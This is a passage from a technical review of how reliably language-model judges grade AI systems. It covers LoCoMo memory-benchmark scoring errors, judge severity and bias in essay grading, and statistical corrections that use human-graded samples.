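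Penfield Labs calculates that a perfect system could score at most 93.6%, assuming the judge always follows the reference, even when it is wrong. Bao and colleagues report a score of 94.55% for a simple system that searches the raw conversation. A system could exceed 93.6% if a lenient judge accepts true answers that differ from false references, or if the system makes the same mistakes as the references. For example, if a question attributes Jon's remark to his friend Gina, a system that ignores who said what could give the expected answer.

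So the wrong references could lower a system's score by anywhere from 0 to 6.4 points, depending on how often the judge happens to accept its answers to those questions. This matters most near the top of the ranking, where a few points separate the systems.

### Vague answers and false details

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini with the published prompt, by writing wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.81% of the vague answers, which identified the right topic but left out every specific detail. It accepted about 11% of the answers that gave a specific false detail, such as the wrong name or date.

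The judge seems to treat a wrong name as an error because it contradicts the reference, even though the prompt would allow it to pass. A vague answer doesn't contradict the reference, so the judge follows the instruction to be generous and accepts it.

Other checks found that judges agree well with people. *A-TMA* (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B's grades with one person's on 100 answers, half of them from LoCoMo. When partly correct answers counted as acceptable, the two agreed on 93 answers, with a kappa of 0.847. With three labels (correct, partly correct and incorrect), agreement on the LoCoMo half was only 72%. Many disagreements involved relative dates, or answers that named the right thing but omitted a necessary qualifier. Such answers are milder versions of the vague ones that Penfield Labs wrote.

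The experts who checked *LazyMem*'s LoCoMo answers found mistakes in the opposite direction. Every error the judge made was to reject a correct answer. Some of these answers also said that the conversation gave no exact date, and the judge ignored the correct part.

The developers of another memory system had five people grade each of 25 LoCoMo answers. GPT-4o-mini matched 98.4% of the human grades, with a kappa of 0.891. Those two figures are consistent only if about 23 of the 25 answers were correct. The check therefore shows that the judge recognized correct answers, but it included only about two incorrect ones.

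The high agreement and the 62.81% are compatible because the mix of answers differs. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge accepts all the correct answers. The first system's mistakes are mostly specific, and the second's are mostly vague. At Penfield Labs' acceptance rates, the results would be:

| | Mostly specific mistakes | Mostly vague mistakes |
|---|---|---|
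| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Vague wrong answers | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong answers with a false detail | 35 | 5 |
| J | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Agreement with a perfect grader | 93.0% | 77.5% |

The same judge looks reliable with the first system and poor with the second, and it scores them 15.5 points apart although they are equally accurate. It would even rank the second system above one that answered 70 questions correctly and gave a false detail in the other 30, because that system would score only 73.3.

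Nobody seems to have published how often real memory systems give vague answers. Chhikara and colleagues told the answering model to use no more than five or six words, which leaves less room for vagueness than a full paragraph, though a vague answer like "she bought a souvenir" still fits. Other papers use other instructions, so the size of this bias probably varies between papers as well as between systems.

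Penfield Labs goes too far in arguing that score differences below 63 points can't be interpreted. The 63% applies only to deliberately vague answers. If two systems make the same kinds of mistakes, this judge could compare them fairly, even though both scores would be too high. A tester can check whether they do by reading about 50 accepted answers from each system and counting the vague ones.

### Regrading with a judge from another company

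Li tested seven systems on 600 LoCoMo questions, 60 from each conversation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers and judged them. To check for self-preference, Li had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 grade the same answers with the same generous instructions. The table shows six of the seven systems. The last column, calculated from Li's agreement rates, is the share of answers Gemini accepted that Claude rejected.

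| System | J, Gemini | J, Claude | Change | Kappa | Accepted by Gemini, rejected by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 79.8 | 77.5 | −2.3 | 0.79 | 6% |
| User as Code | 78.8 | 75.7 | −3.1 | 0.77 | 7% |
| MemMachine | 72.7 | 68.2 | −4.5 | 0.80 | 9% |
| Hindsight | 69.7 | 65.3 | −4.4 | 0.77 | 10% |
| A-MEM | 51.8 | 47.0 | −4.8 | 0.84 | 12% |
| Mem0 | 29.3 | 23.3 | −6.0 | 0.74 | 27% |

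All seven systems lost between 2.3 and 6.0 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable when the gaps are this large, but J is not a precise estimate of the percentage of correct answers. No person graded these answers, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

The weaker systems generally lost more. Li attributes the differences to short, ambiguous answers and incorrectly says MemMachine had the second-largest drop, when three systems lost more. A simpler explanation for most of the pattern may be that weaker systems have more wrong answers for a lenient judge to accept. This leniency narrows the gap between systems, as with the AMA-Bench judge. Li's system led Mem0 by 49.5 points with Gemini as judge and by 52.4 with Claude.

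Mem0's low score here isn't a fair measure of the product, because Li ran it with a different answering model and search database than the original paper used. In a check on 60 LongMemEval questions, restoring the original answering model raised Mem0's score from 24% to 41%, and changing the database raised it to 47%.

On the full LongMemEval, the two judges' scores differed by less than 2 points for every system, with kappas from 0.89 to 0.97. Li suggests the answers there are more often phrases copied from the conversation, which are easier to check.

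Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when all the judges were OpenAI models. Four of the company's smaller models graded 595 answers, half of which GPT-4o-mini had originally accepted. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.89 on LongMemEval and 0.68 on LoCoMo. Across all the answers, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the original labels on 92.6%, but GPT-5-nano agreed on only 83.6%. Models from one company may share biases, so agreement between models from different companies could be lower.

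In each pair of results, the same judges graded both benchmarks, so weak judges can't be the whole explanation. LoCoMo's questions, references and grading instructions probably leave more open to interpretation than the other benchmark's.

### What a standard deviation of 0.15 leaves out

In Mem0's reported score of "66.88 ± 0.15", the 0.15 shows only how much the total moved between runs on the same questions. It doesn't cover the choice of questions, which matters far more, so we can't conclude that Mem0's true score is almost certainly between 66.5 and 67.3.

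If the 1,540 questions are a random sample of the questions people might ask, the 95% interval for a score of 67% is:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,540) ≈ 0.023

So the score could be about 2.3 points too high or too low, and more runs on the same questions would barely change that. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda et al., 2026) reports intervals of this kind, using the bootstrap, which draws many new sets of questions at random from the original set and recalculates the score for each. With all 1,986 questions, the intervals extended about 2 points either way.

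Even this is optimistic, because the questions come from only ten conversations. If a system misunderstands one conversation, it may get many related questions wrong. Li's system answered 60 questions on each of five conversations, and its accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 90%. If that spread is typical, the interval for new conversations is roughly twice as wide. Adding conversations would therefore help more than adding questions about the same ten.

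Li compares two systems on the same questions with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. For example, when Li replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4 in the User as Code system, the Gemini version alone was right on 11 of the 120 questions and the GPT version alone on 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same reasoning applies to Mem0's graph version, which led the ordinary version by 1.56 points, or 24 answers. That lead is much larger than the standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.17, but it would be statistically significant only if the two versions had different results on fewer than about 150 of the 1,540 questions, or 10%. The two versions of Li's system differed on 17%. Chhikara and colleagues don't report how often the two Mem0 versions differed, so readers can't tell whether the graph memory helped.

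### Three questions out of 96

The intervals are much wider for single categories. At 67% correct, the 95% interval for a category of 96 questions is about 9 points either way.

To use this figure, readers need to know which category has 96 questions, and the *Mem0* paper seems to have mixed up the labels. Bao and colleagues noticed that Mem0's category scores, weighted by the number of questions in each category, give an overall J of 62.14, but the published total is 66.88. They kept both figures without explaining the difference.

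The numbers fit if three labels are in the wrong place:

| Label in the *Mem0* paper | Mem0's score | Size that fits | Category of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 67.13 | 282 | Multi-hop |
| Multi-hop | 51.15 | 96 | Open-domain |
| Open-domain | 72.93 | 841 | Single-hop |
| Temporal | 55.51 | 321 | Temporal |

With these sizes, the weighted average is exactly 66.88. The weighted averages for the five other systems with category scores also match their published totals to two decimal places.

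The standard deviations provide further evidence. Mem0 scored 51.15 ± 0.31 in the column labelled "multi-hop", which is the result if the judge accepted 49 of 96 answers in nine runs and 50 in the other. The count changed by one answer across ten runs (960 gradings), while the 95% interval for a score of 51% on 96 questions is ±10 points.

*Mem0* states that its system "clearly outperforms" the others on multi-hop questions. The runner-up in that column, LangMem, scored 47.92, which is 46 out of 96, so the lead is about three questions. Those are probably open-domain questions, for which LoCoMo's references are least likely to cover every good answer.

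The labels also affect later papers that copy the scores. In Bao and colleagues' main table, Mem0 scores 72.93 on open-domain questions, close to the best systems. When other researchers ran Mem0 themselves with the same answering model, it scored between 37.5 and 40.6 in that category.

### One system, many scores

Mem0's overall score depends heavily on who runs the test:

| Source of the score | Mem0's J |
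|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 66.9 |
| Shu and colleagues | 49.7 |
| Li, with Gemini as judge | 29.3 |

These scores come from different answering models, versions of Mem0, judges and sets of questions. Shu and colleagues, for instance, used the open-source version and included the adversarial questions. Hebb Mind cites a user who ran Mem0's public evaluation code and got about 20%. It also reports that another audit lowered Zep's claimed 84% to 58.44%. The companies dispute each other's results, and Mem0 has accused Zep of setting up its system incorrectly.

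Scores differ by about 38 points between papers, so a standard deviation of 0.15 is irrelevant when comparing a new system with a published score. A fairer comparison runs both systems on the same questions, with the same answering model, judge and prompt, as Li did. The tester should also save the answers so others can regrade them with a stricter prompt.

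## Essay grading: scores that repeat well and are still wrong

An essay has no single right answer, so a judge usually grades it with a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each level, rather than a reference answer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested how well language models do this, and measured separately how harsh each judge is, how much its scores vary between repeats, and how close they come to human marks.

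The method works for any numerical score. The main finding, that repeated scoring can't correct a harsh judge, applies equally to grading against a reference. The errors would probably differ in size, because a reference leaves the judge less to decide. The judges had to reply with scores alone, so judges that reason first might do better.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The study used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each has a human mark from 0 to 200 on each of five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000. The marks come from essay-correction websites, and nobody knows who gave them. The study also used 1,400 English essays from four sets in ASAP, a public collection from 2012. Two trained people marked each English essay.

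Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before the English essays, which left eleven models for those. The 110,571 requests cost about $460 in total.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. This makes it harder to choose hypotheses afterward to fit the results.

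| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges differ greatly in severity | Held |
| A few repeats make a judge's score dependable | Held |
| The best judge is as accurate as a second trained person | Failed on three of four essay sets |
| Correcting for severity changes which judges rank best | No detectable change |
| Judges show more halo than people | Narrowly held, then reversed in a later check |
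| New versions change severity but not agreement with people | Failed, because agreement changed too |

The fourth result is weak evidence of no effect, since the test could only have detected large changes in the ranking.

### Splitting the variation in scores

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for finding where the differences between scores come from. In an invented example of how it splits one score, the average over all essays and judges is 60 out of 100, and one judge gives one essay 77.

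- The essay averages 70 across all judges, so 10 of the extra 17 points come from the essay.
- The judge averages 64 across all essays, so 4 points come from its leniency.
- Those parts predict a score of 74, but the judge's repeats on this essay average 75. The extra point is an interaction: this judge likes this essay more than the other judges do.
- The remaining 2 points are noise in this repeat.

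Doing this for every score gives a variance for each source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the variances are 50 for essays, 25 for judges, 15 for the interaction and 10 for repeats. If the question is whether the same judge would give a similar score again, only the repeats count as error:

dependability of the mean of k repeats = essay / (essay + repeat / k)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form. If the question is whether a different judge would give a similar score, severity and the interaction count as error too:

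dependability across judges = essay / (essay + judge + interaction + repeat / k)

| Repeats averaged | Same judge | Different judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Repeated scoring soon makes the first figure almost perfect but barely changes the second. A judge's severity doesn't change the ranking of the essays, so a tester who only needs a ranking can ignore the judge variance. A single score then has a dependability of 50 / 75, or 0.67.

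### Dependable but inaccurate

On the Brazilian essays, differences between essays made up 60% of the variance in scores, differences in severity between judges 17%, interactions between judge and essay 15%, and differences between repeats only 8%. Nine of the twelve judges each reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single score. The other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two scores.

Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, but hardly changed how severely each judge graded.

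The same variances give a much lower figure for agreement with a different judge. Dependability across judges is 0.60 for a single score and 0.63 for three repeats, and it cannot exceed 0.65 however many repeats are used.

Dependable scores can still be wrong. To test accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical error (the root mean square error) with the typical difference between the two people who marked the same ASAP essays:

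| ASAP set | Best judge | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge won only on set 8, by 0.11 points on a scale that spans 25 points. The comparison also favors the judges, because it uses the best of eleven, chosen after the results were known.

### Severity

Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The 219-point gap between these two judges would be the same even if the websites' human marks were wrong. All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not see this gap.

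On every set of English essays, all eleven judges were harsher than the trained human graders. The judges' average scores were lower by 12% to 31% of the score range, while the two human graders differed by at most 1%.

This matters most when a decision depends on the score. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's.

A model's severity also varies with the kind of essay and can vary with the rubric's wording. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on the Brazilian essays but scored the English ones below human graders by an average of 19% of the score range. Rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' ranking by severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it more in English (0.56). A tester therefore has to measure a judge's severity on the kind of essay it will grade, with the rubric it will use.

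Adding a constant to each judge's scores removes only part of the error. Estimating that constant from 100 human-marked essays lowered the average typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160. Much of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays. On two of the English sets, judges were also harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which a constant can't correct. One set showed no such pattern, and another showed the reverse.

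### Halo

A judge that gives an essay high marks for style may also give it too many for argument, which is the halo effect. But good essays tend to do well on every criterion, so high correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then measured how strongly the prediction errors correlated between criteria.

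On the Brazilian essays, this correlation averaged 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The average was 0.15 for the people who marked two of the English sets, but the essays, criteria and languages were all different, so the gap may not mean the judges had more halo. When the judges scored those English sets on the same criteria as the people, their medians were lower than the people's, at 0.19 against 0.36 to 0.47 on one set and 0.37 against 0.53 to 0.59 on the other.

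The people's marks were the same in both comparisons. Their halo figures rose because the second model also included the judges' scores. Since the measure is this sensitive to the model, it is still unclear whether judges or people have more halo.

There is better evidence for the remedy, which is to score each criterion in a separate request. It lowered the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

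### New versions of the same judge

All five changes of model version or generation in the study shifted the average score on the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain:

| Change | Shift, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

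If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, its average would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Sonnet 4.6's scores had a slightly higher correlation with the human marks (0.53 against 0.51), so the change would look like an improvement by that measure.

Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, clearly changed in four of the five cases where severity shifted, though Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. Tracking kappa can therefore reveal a change, but not whether the new version is harsher or more lenient.

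Grading the same essays with both versions shows directly whether the scores have shifted. With 20 essays, this check would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the other, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays. All the judges ran on Amazon's cloud service, so some of the shifts may come from how the service runs the models. A school using the service would still see the same change in its scores.

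### Favourite numbers

Some scoring errors occur because a model favors certain numbers. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences. On a scale from 0 to 9, the aligned models gave most translations a score near 8, even where the human scores were spread very differently. Models whose scores clustered more tended to agree less with people.

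Aligned models were still usually the better judges, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce the clustering. A higher temperature spread the scores out but didn't make them more accurate. Changing the scoring range worked best, but no range suited every model. For grammar corrections, replacing the 0–9 scale with 1–5 raised Mistral's correlation with human scores from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowered Qwen's from 0.37 to 0.35.

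*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured models' preference for certain numbers directly by asking five small models for random numbers. Llama tended to choose the highest numbers, while Qwen and Mistral often chose 1. The researchers then lowered the probability of those numbers when each model graded.

For judging how similar two sentences are, the correction raised the average rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of that gain came from Llama, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average. The correction barely helped when the models rated helpfulness. Most of them gave too many 3s, but 3 was not among the numbers they picked most often when asked for a random number, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely.

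### The range and order of the scale

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a scale from 1 to 5 and one from 2 to 6 don't work equally well, although both have five levels. The table shows rank correlations with human scores for the coherence of news summaries.

| Range | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
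| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.336 | 0.398 |

The correction, called contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family. If both models overuse the same number, subtracting part of the smaller model's preference for it makes the larger model's score depend more on its judgement. It helped Qwen most on the ranges where Qwen did badly. Like Asato and colleagues' method, it requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

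The order of the levels in the rubric also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated five-level rubrics so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose every position close to 20% of the time.

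Changing the order changed which answer scored highest for 15% to 41% of the questions. Averaging scores from ten different orders matched human judgments better than averaging ten repeats in one order, mainly for the judges with a strong preference. For GPT-OSS-20B on the news summaries, the correlation rose by 0.083. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about two thirds of the gain.

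For five of the six judges, position bias was weakest on scales with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine, so reducing the scale to two levels doesn't avoid it. A prompt that asks for "correct" or "incorrect" could have the same bias, and a tester can check by swapping the two options.

Some prompts also show the judge an example answer with its score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats that score as another possible source of bias. A reference answer without a score avoids this risk.

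Most of these experiments used small open models, so the biases may be weaker in the strongest judges of 2026.

### Comparing scores from two judges

Replacing a judge with a new model may not make grading more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Of the 18 steps from one model to the next, only two brought a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest.

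On 200 answers to technical questions from the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, the largest Qwen3 judge matched fewer of the human labels than the smallest (53% versus 59.5%), though a gap that size could be chance.

Padding can also affect judges differently. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler text to answers, and their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Norman and colleagues had correlated verdicts with length and found almost no verbosity bias in MiniMax M2.7. The padding test is more direct and suggests the bias has shrunk but not disappeared.

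Scores are harder to compare than verdicts because judges use scales differently. One judge may use every score from 1 to 5, and another only 3, 4 and 5. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate an answer's quality from the judge's use of the scale. Their model is:

probability of scoring k or higher = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

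The parameter *a* measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A judge that rarely gives a 5 has a high threshold for 5. If a judge never gives a 1 or a 2, there is no data for estimating its lower thresholds, so the researchers compared the quality estimates instead.

Before comparing seven model judges with people, researchers made small changes to the prompts, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. No judge stayed consistent on every criterion. More detailed instructions often helped. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised the reliability of scores for how natural a dialogue sounded from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

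On text tasks, judges and people generally agreed about which answers were better but spread them differently over the scale. But this comparison can miss how harshly a judge grades, because the statistical model assumes that quality averages about zero for every judge. If a judge marked everything one point lower, the change would mostly appear in its thresholds rather than its quality estimates.

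Raw scores from two judges are therefore comparable only after someone measures the offset between them on answers that both have graded. Rankings are safer to compare, but they still differ between judges. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, the variances imply a correlation of about 0.72 between single scores from two judges, and about 0.80 if repeated scoring removed all the noise. When a tester changes the judge, the cleanest solution is to regrade the old answers with the new judge.

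### Panels of judges

To see how much voting helps, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate when one judge votes several times on the same answer, and used a formula that includes this correlation to predict the panel's accuracy. Applied to a judge that is right 80% of the time, their formula gives:

| Correlation of errors | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
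| 0.3 | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |

On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the measured correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3, so voting barely helped. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The judges on these panels came from different model families but shared a prompt, and probably found many of the same answers difficult.

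A mixed panel helps when some judges are harsh and others lenient, because their biases partly cancel out. With the variances from the Brazilian essays, one score from each of three judges has a dependability of 0.82 across judges, compared with 0.63 for three scores from one judge. But on the English essays, where every judge was harsh, the average of all eleven judges would still be below the human marks by about 19% of the score range.

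## Correcting a judge's score with a sample graded by people

Repeated grading can't remove a judge's bias, but if people grade a sample of the same answers, a tester can measure the bias and correct the judge's average score. This gives a better score for the whole system, although it doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong on the answers people didn't grade.

### The judge as an imperfect test

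Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong result. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The answers a judge accepts are a mixture of right answers it recognized and wrong answers it missed:

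observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, provide error rates to try this on. They checked 100 verdicts by hand from each of three judges on grade-school mathematics. Gemma 2 27B had a false positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%. Suppose this means that Gemma accepted 15% of the wrong answers and GPT-4o rejected 10% of the right ones. For a system that answers 60% of questions correctly, the results would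 be:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 85% | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 66% | (0.66 + 0.85 − 1) / (1 + 0.85 − 1) = 60% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% | (0.54 + 1 − 1) / (0.90 + 1 − 1) = 60% |

However, the paper doesn't define the rates, which could instead be shares of all 100 verdicts. Gemma would then have accepted 15 wrong answers. If 40 of the 100 answers were wrong, its specificity would be 62.5%, and its score for this system would be 75%. Printing the four counts, as *AMA-Bench* does, avoids the ambiguity.

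Many judges make both kinds of mistake. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% would score this system at 60%, its true accuracy, because the judge's errors cancel. But it would score a system with a true accuracy of 30% at 37.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% at 82.5%. The 60-point gap between those two systems shrinks to 45 points because the judge multiplies every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here.

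### A wider interval

The error rates are only estimates from a sample, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. If the judge grades n answers and people grade a separate sample of r right answers and w wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / w + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / r] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

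If the same judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, and the human-graded sample has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the ordinary 95% interval extends 3 points either way and the corrected one 7.2. The ordinary interval is narrower only because it is calculated as if the judge made no errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the errors cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

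The published interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the observed rate. This prevents a judge that made no mistakes in a small sample from looking perfect.

The formula gives unreliable scores when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so the divisor is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. The observed rate should then be between 50% and 60% for any system. A one-point error in that rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score, and an observed rate of 62% gives an impossible score of 120%. With the sample sizes above, the interval would extend about 76 points either way.

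When the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects add up to exactly 1, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Its verdicts then contain no information about which answers are right, and the correction formula divides by zero. GPT-4o came very close to this when it graded science answers against false references in *Judging Against the Reference* (by a different Lee).

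### Dividing the human-graded sample

Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of ten right and ten wrong answers, and then using its error rates to divide the rest of the sample:

wrong answers / right answers = (1 / observed rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

With a budget of 200 human grades and a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, this means grading 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones if the judge accepts 60% of the test answers. If it accepts 90%, the split is 176 to 24. In the second case, most of the test answers are probably right, so an error in the estimated sensitivity affects the score more than an error in the estimated specificity.

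Nobody knows which answers are right until people have graded them, but a random sample is often close to the recommended split. For the system with 60% accuracy, 200 random answers would include about 120 right and 80 wrong. The pilot is also too small to be very informative, since a judge that rejects 10% of right answers would reject none in 35% of pilots.

A random sample is usually the simplest good choice. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict can badly distort the estimates. For example, if people grade only answers that the judge accepted, the judge's measured sensitivity will always be 100%.

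According to the paper, about 200 human grades are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but its example is unusual. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it accepts 30% of the answers, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even with that part removed, the paper's formula gives a width of about 13 points with an even split and 11 with the recommended one. If the same judge accepted 50% of the answers, getting the width under 10 points would take almost 900 human grades with an even split.

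### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the average directly without estimating the two error rates:

estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the graded sample

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and accepts 66%. People grade another 100 random answers from the same system and accept 58. The judge accepts 65 of those 100, including 8 that people rejected, and rejects 1 that they accepted. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample is 7 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 7 = 59%.

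The 95% interval is about ±6.4 points, compared with ±9.7 for the 100 human grades alone. It is narrower because the human and judge verdicts usually match, so their difference varies less than the human verdicts do.

With a poor judge, the differences can vary so much that the estimate is worse than using the human grades alone. A later version therefore gives the judge a weight:

estimate = average human score + weight × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the graded sample)

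A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. In the example, the best weight is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 58 + 0.77 × (66 − 65) = 58.8%, plus or minus 6 points. Without the judge, people would have to grade about 260 answers to get the same precision.

### How many human grades a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any unbiased correction can save. Even with unlimited judge grades, it can multiply the value of the human grades by no more than:

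1 / (1 − correlation²)

Suppose the judge and people both mark answers right or wrong, and people grade a random sample. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested system answers correctly, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones is at most 0.5. Adding judge grades then at most doubles the value of the human grades, so 100 human grades plus any number of judge grades are worth no more than 200 human grades.

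The saving is often smaller. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 5 of the 10 wrong answers and rejects 5 of the right ones. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but the squared correlation between its grades and theirs is about 0.2, so the saving is only a factor of 1.25.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the tested system can save more. With half as many mistakes, the limit is 4, and with a tenth as many, it is 20.

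Dorner and colleagues also estimated the possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers, and the factor stayed below 2 except when much stronger judges graded Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 for a model stronger than the judge.

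None of these judges had a reference answer. Having one often makes judging much easier than answering, so the limit of 2 may not apply. The *AMA-Bench* judge agreed with people on 92.7% of answers from a system that was right 68.3% of the time, which allows a factor of about 3.3. For Claude Opus 5.5 with references in the solar-cell study, the factor could be roughly 30.

### Choosing the sample size

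The table shows how many randomly chosen answers people would need to grade for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. It assumes a true accuracy of 60%, unlimited judge grades and the best weight for prediction-powered inference. Without a judge, people would need to grade 369 answers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
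| 98% | 97% | 40 | 36 |
| 90% | 85% | 287 | 161 |
| 70% | 70% | 2,017 | 312 |
| 60% | 50% | about 37,500 | 365 |

With a weak judge, the correction formula gives a far worse estimate than the human grades alone. It uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of answers that people accepted, which is the most direct evidence about the system. Prediction-powered inference uses that share as well.

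Lee and colleagues calculate when their formula gives a better estimate than human grades alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the formula is better only for systems with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test based on human preferences.

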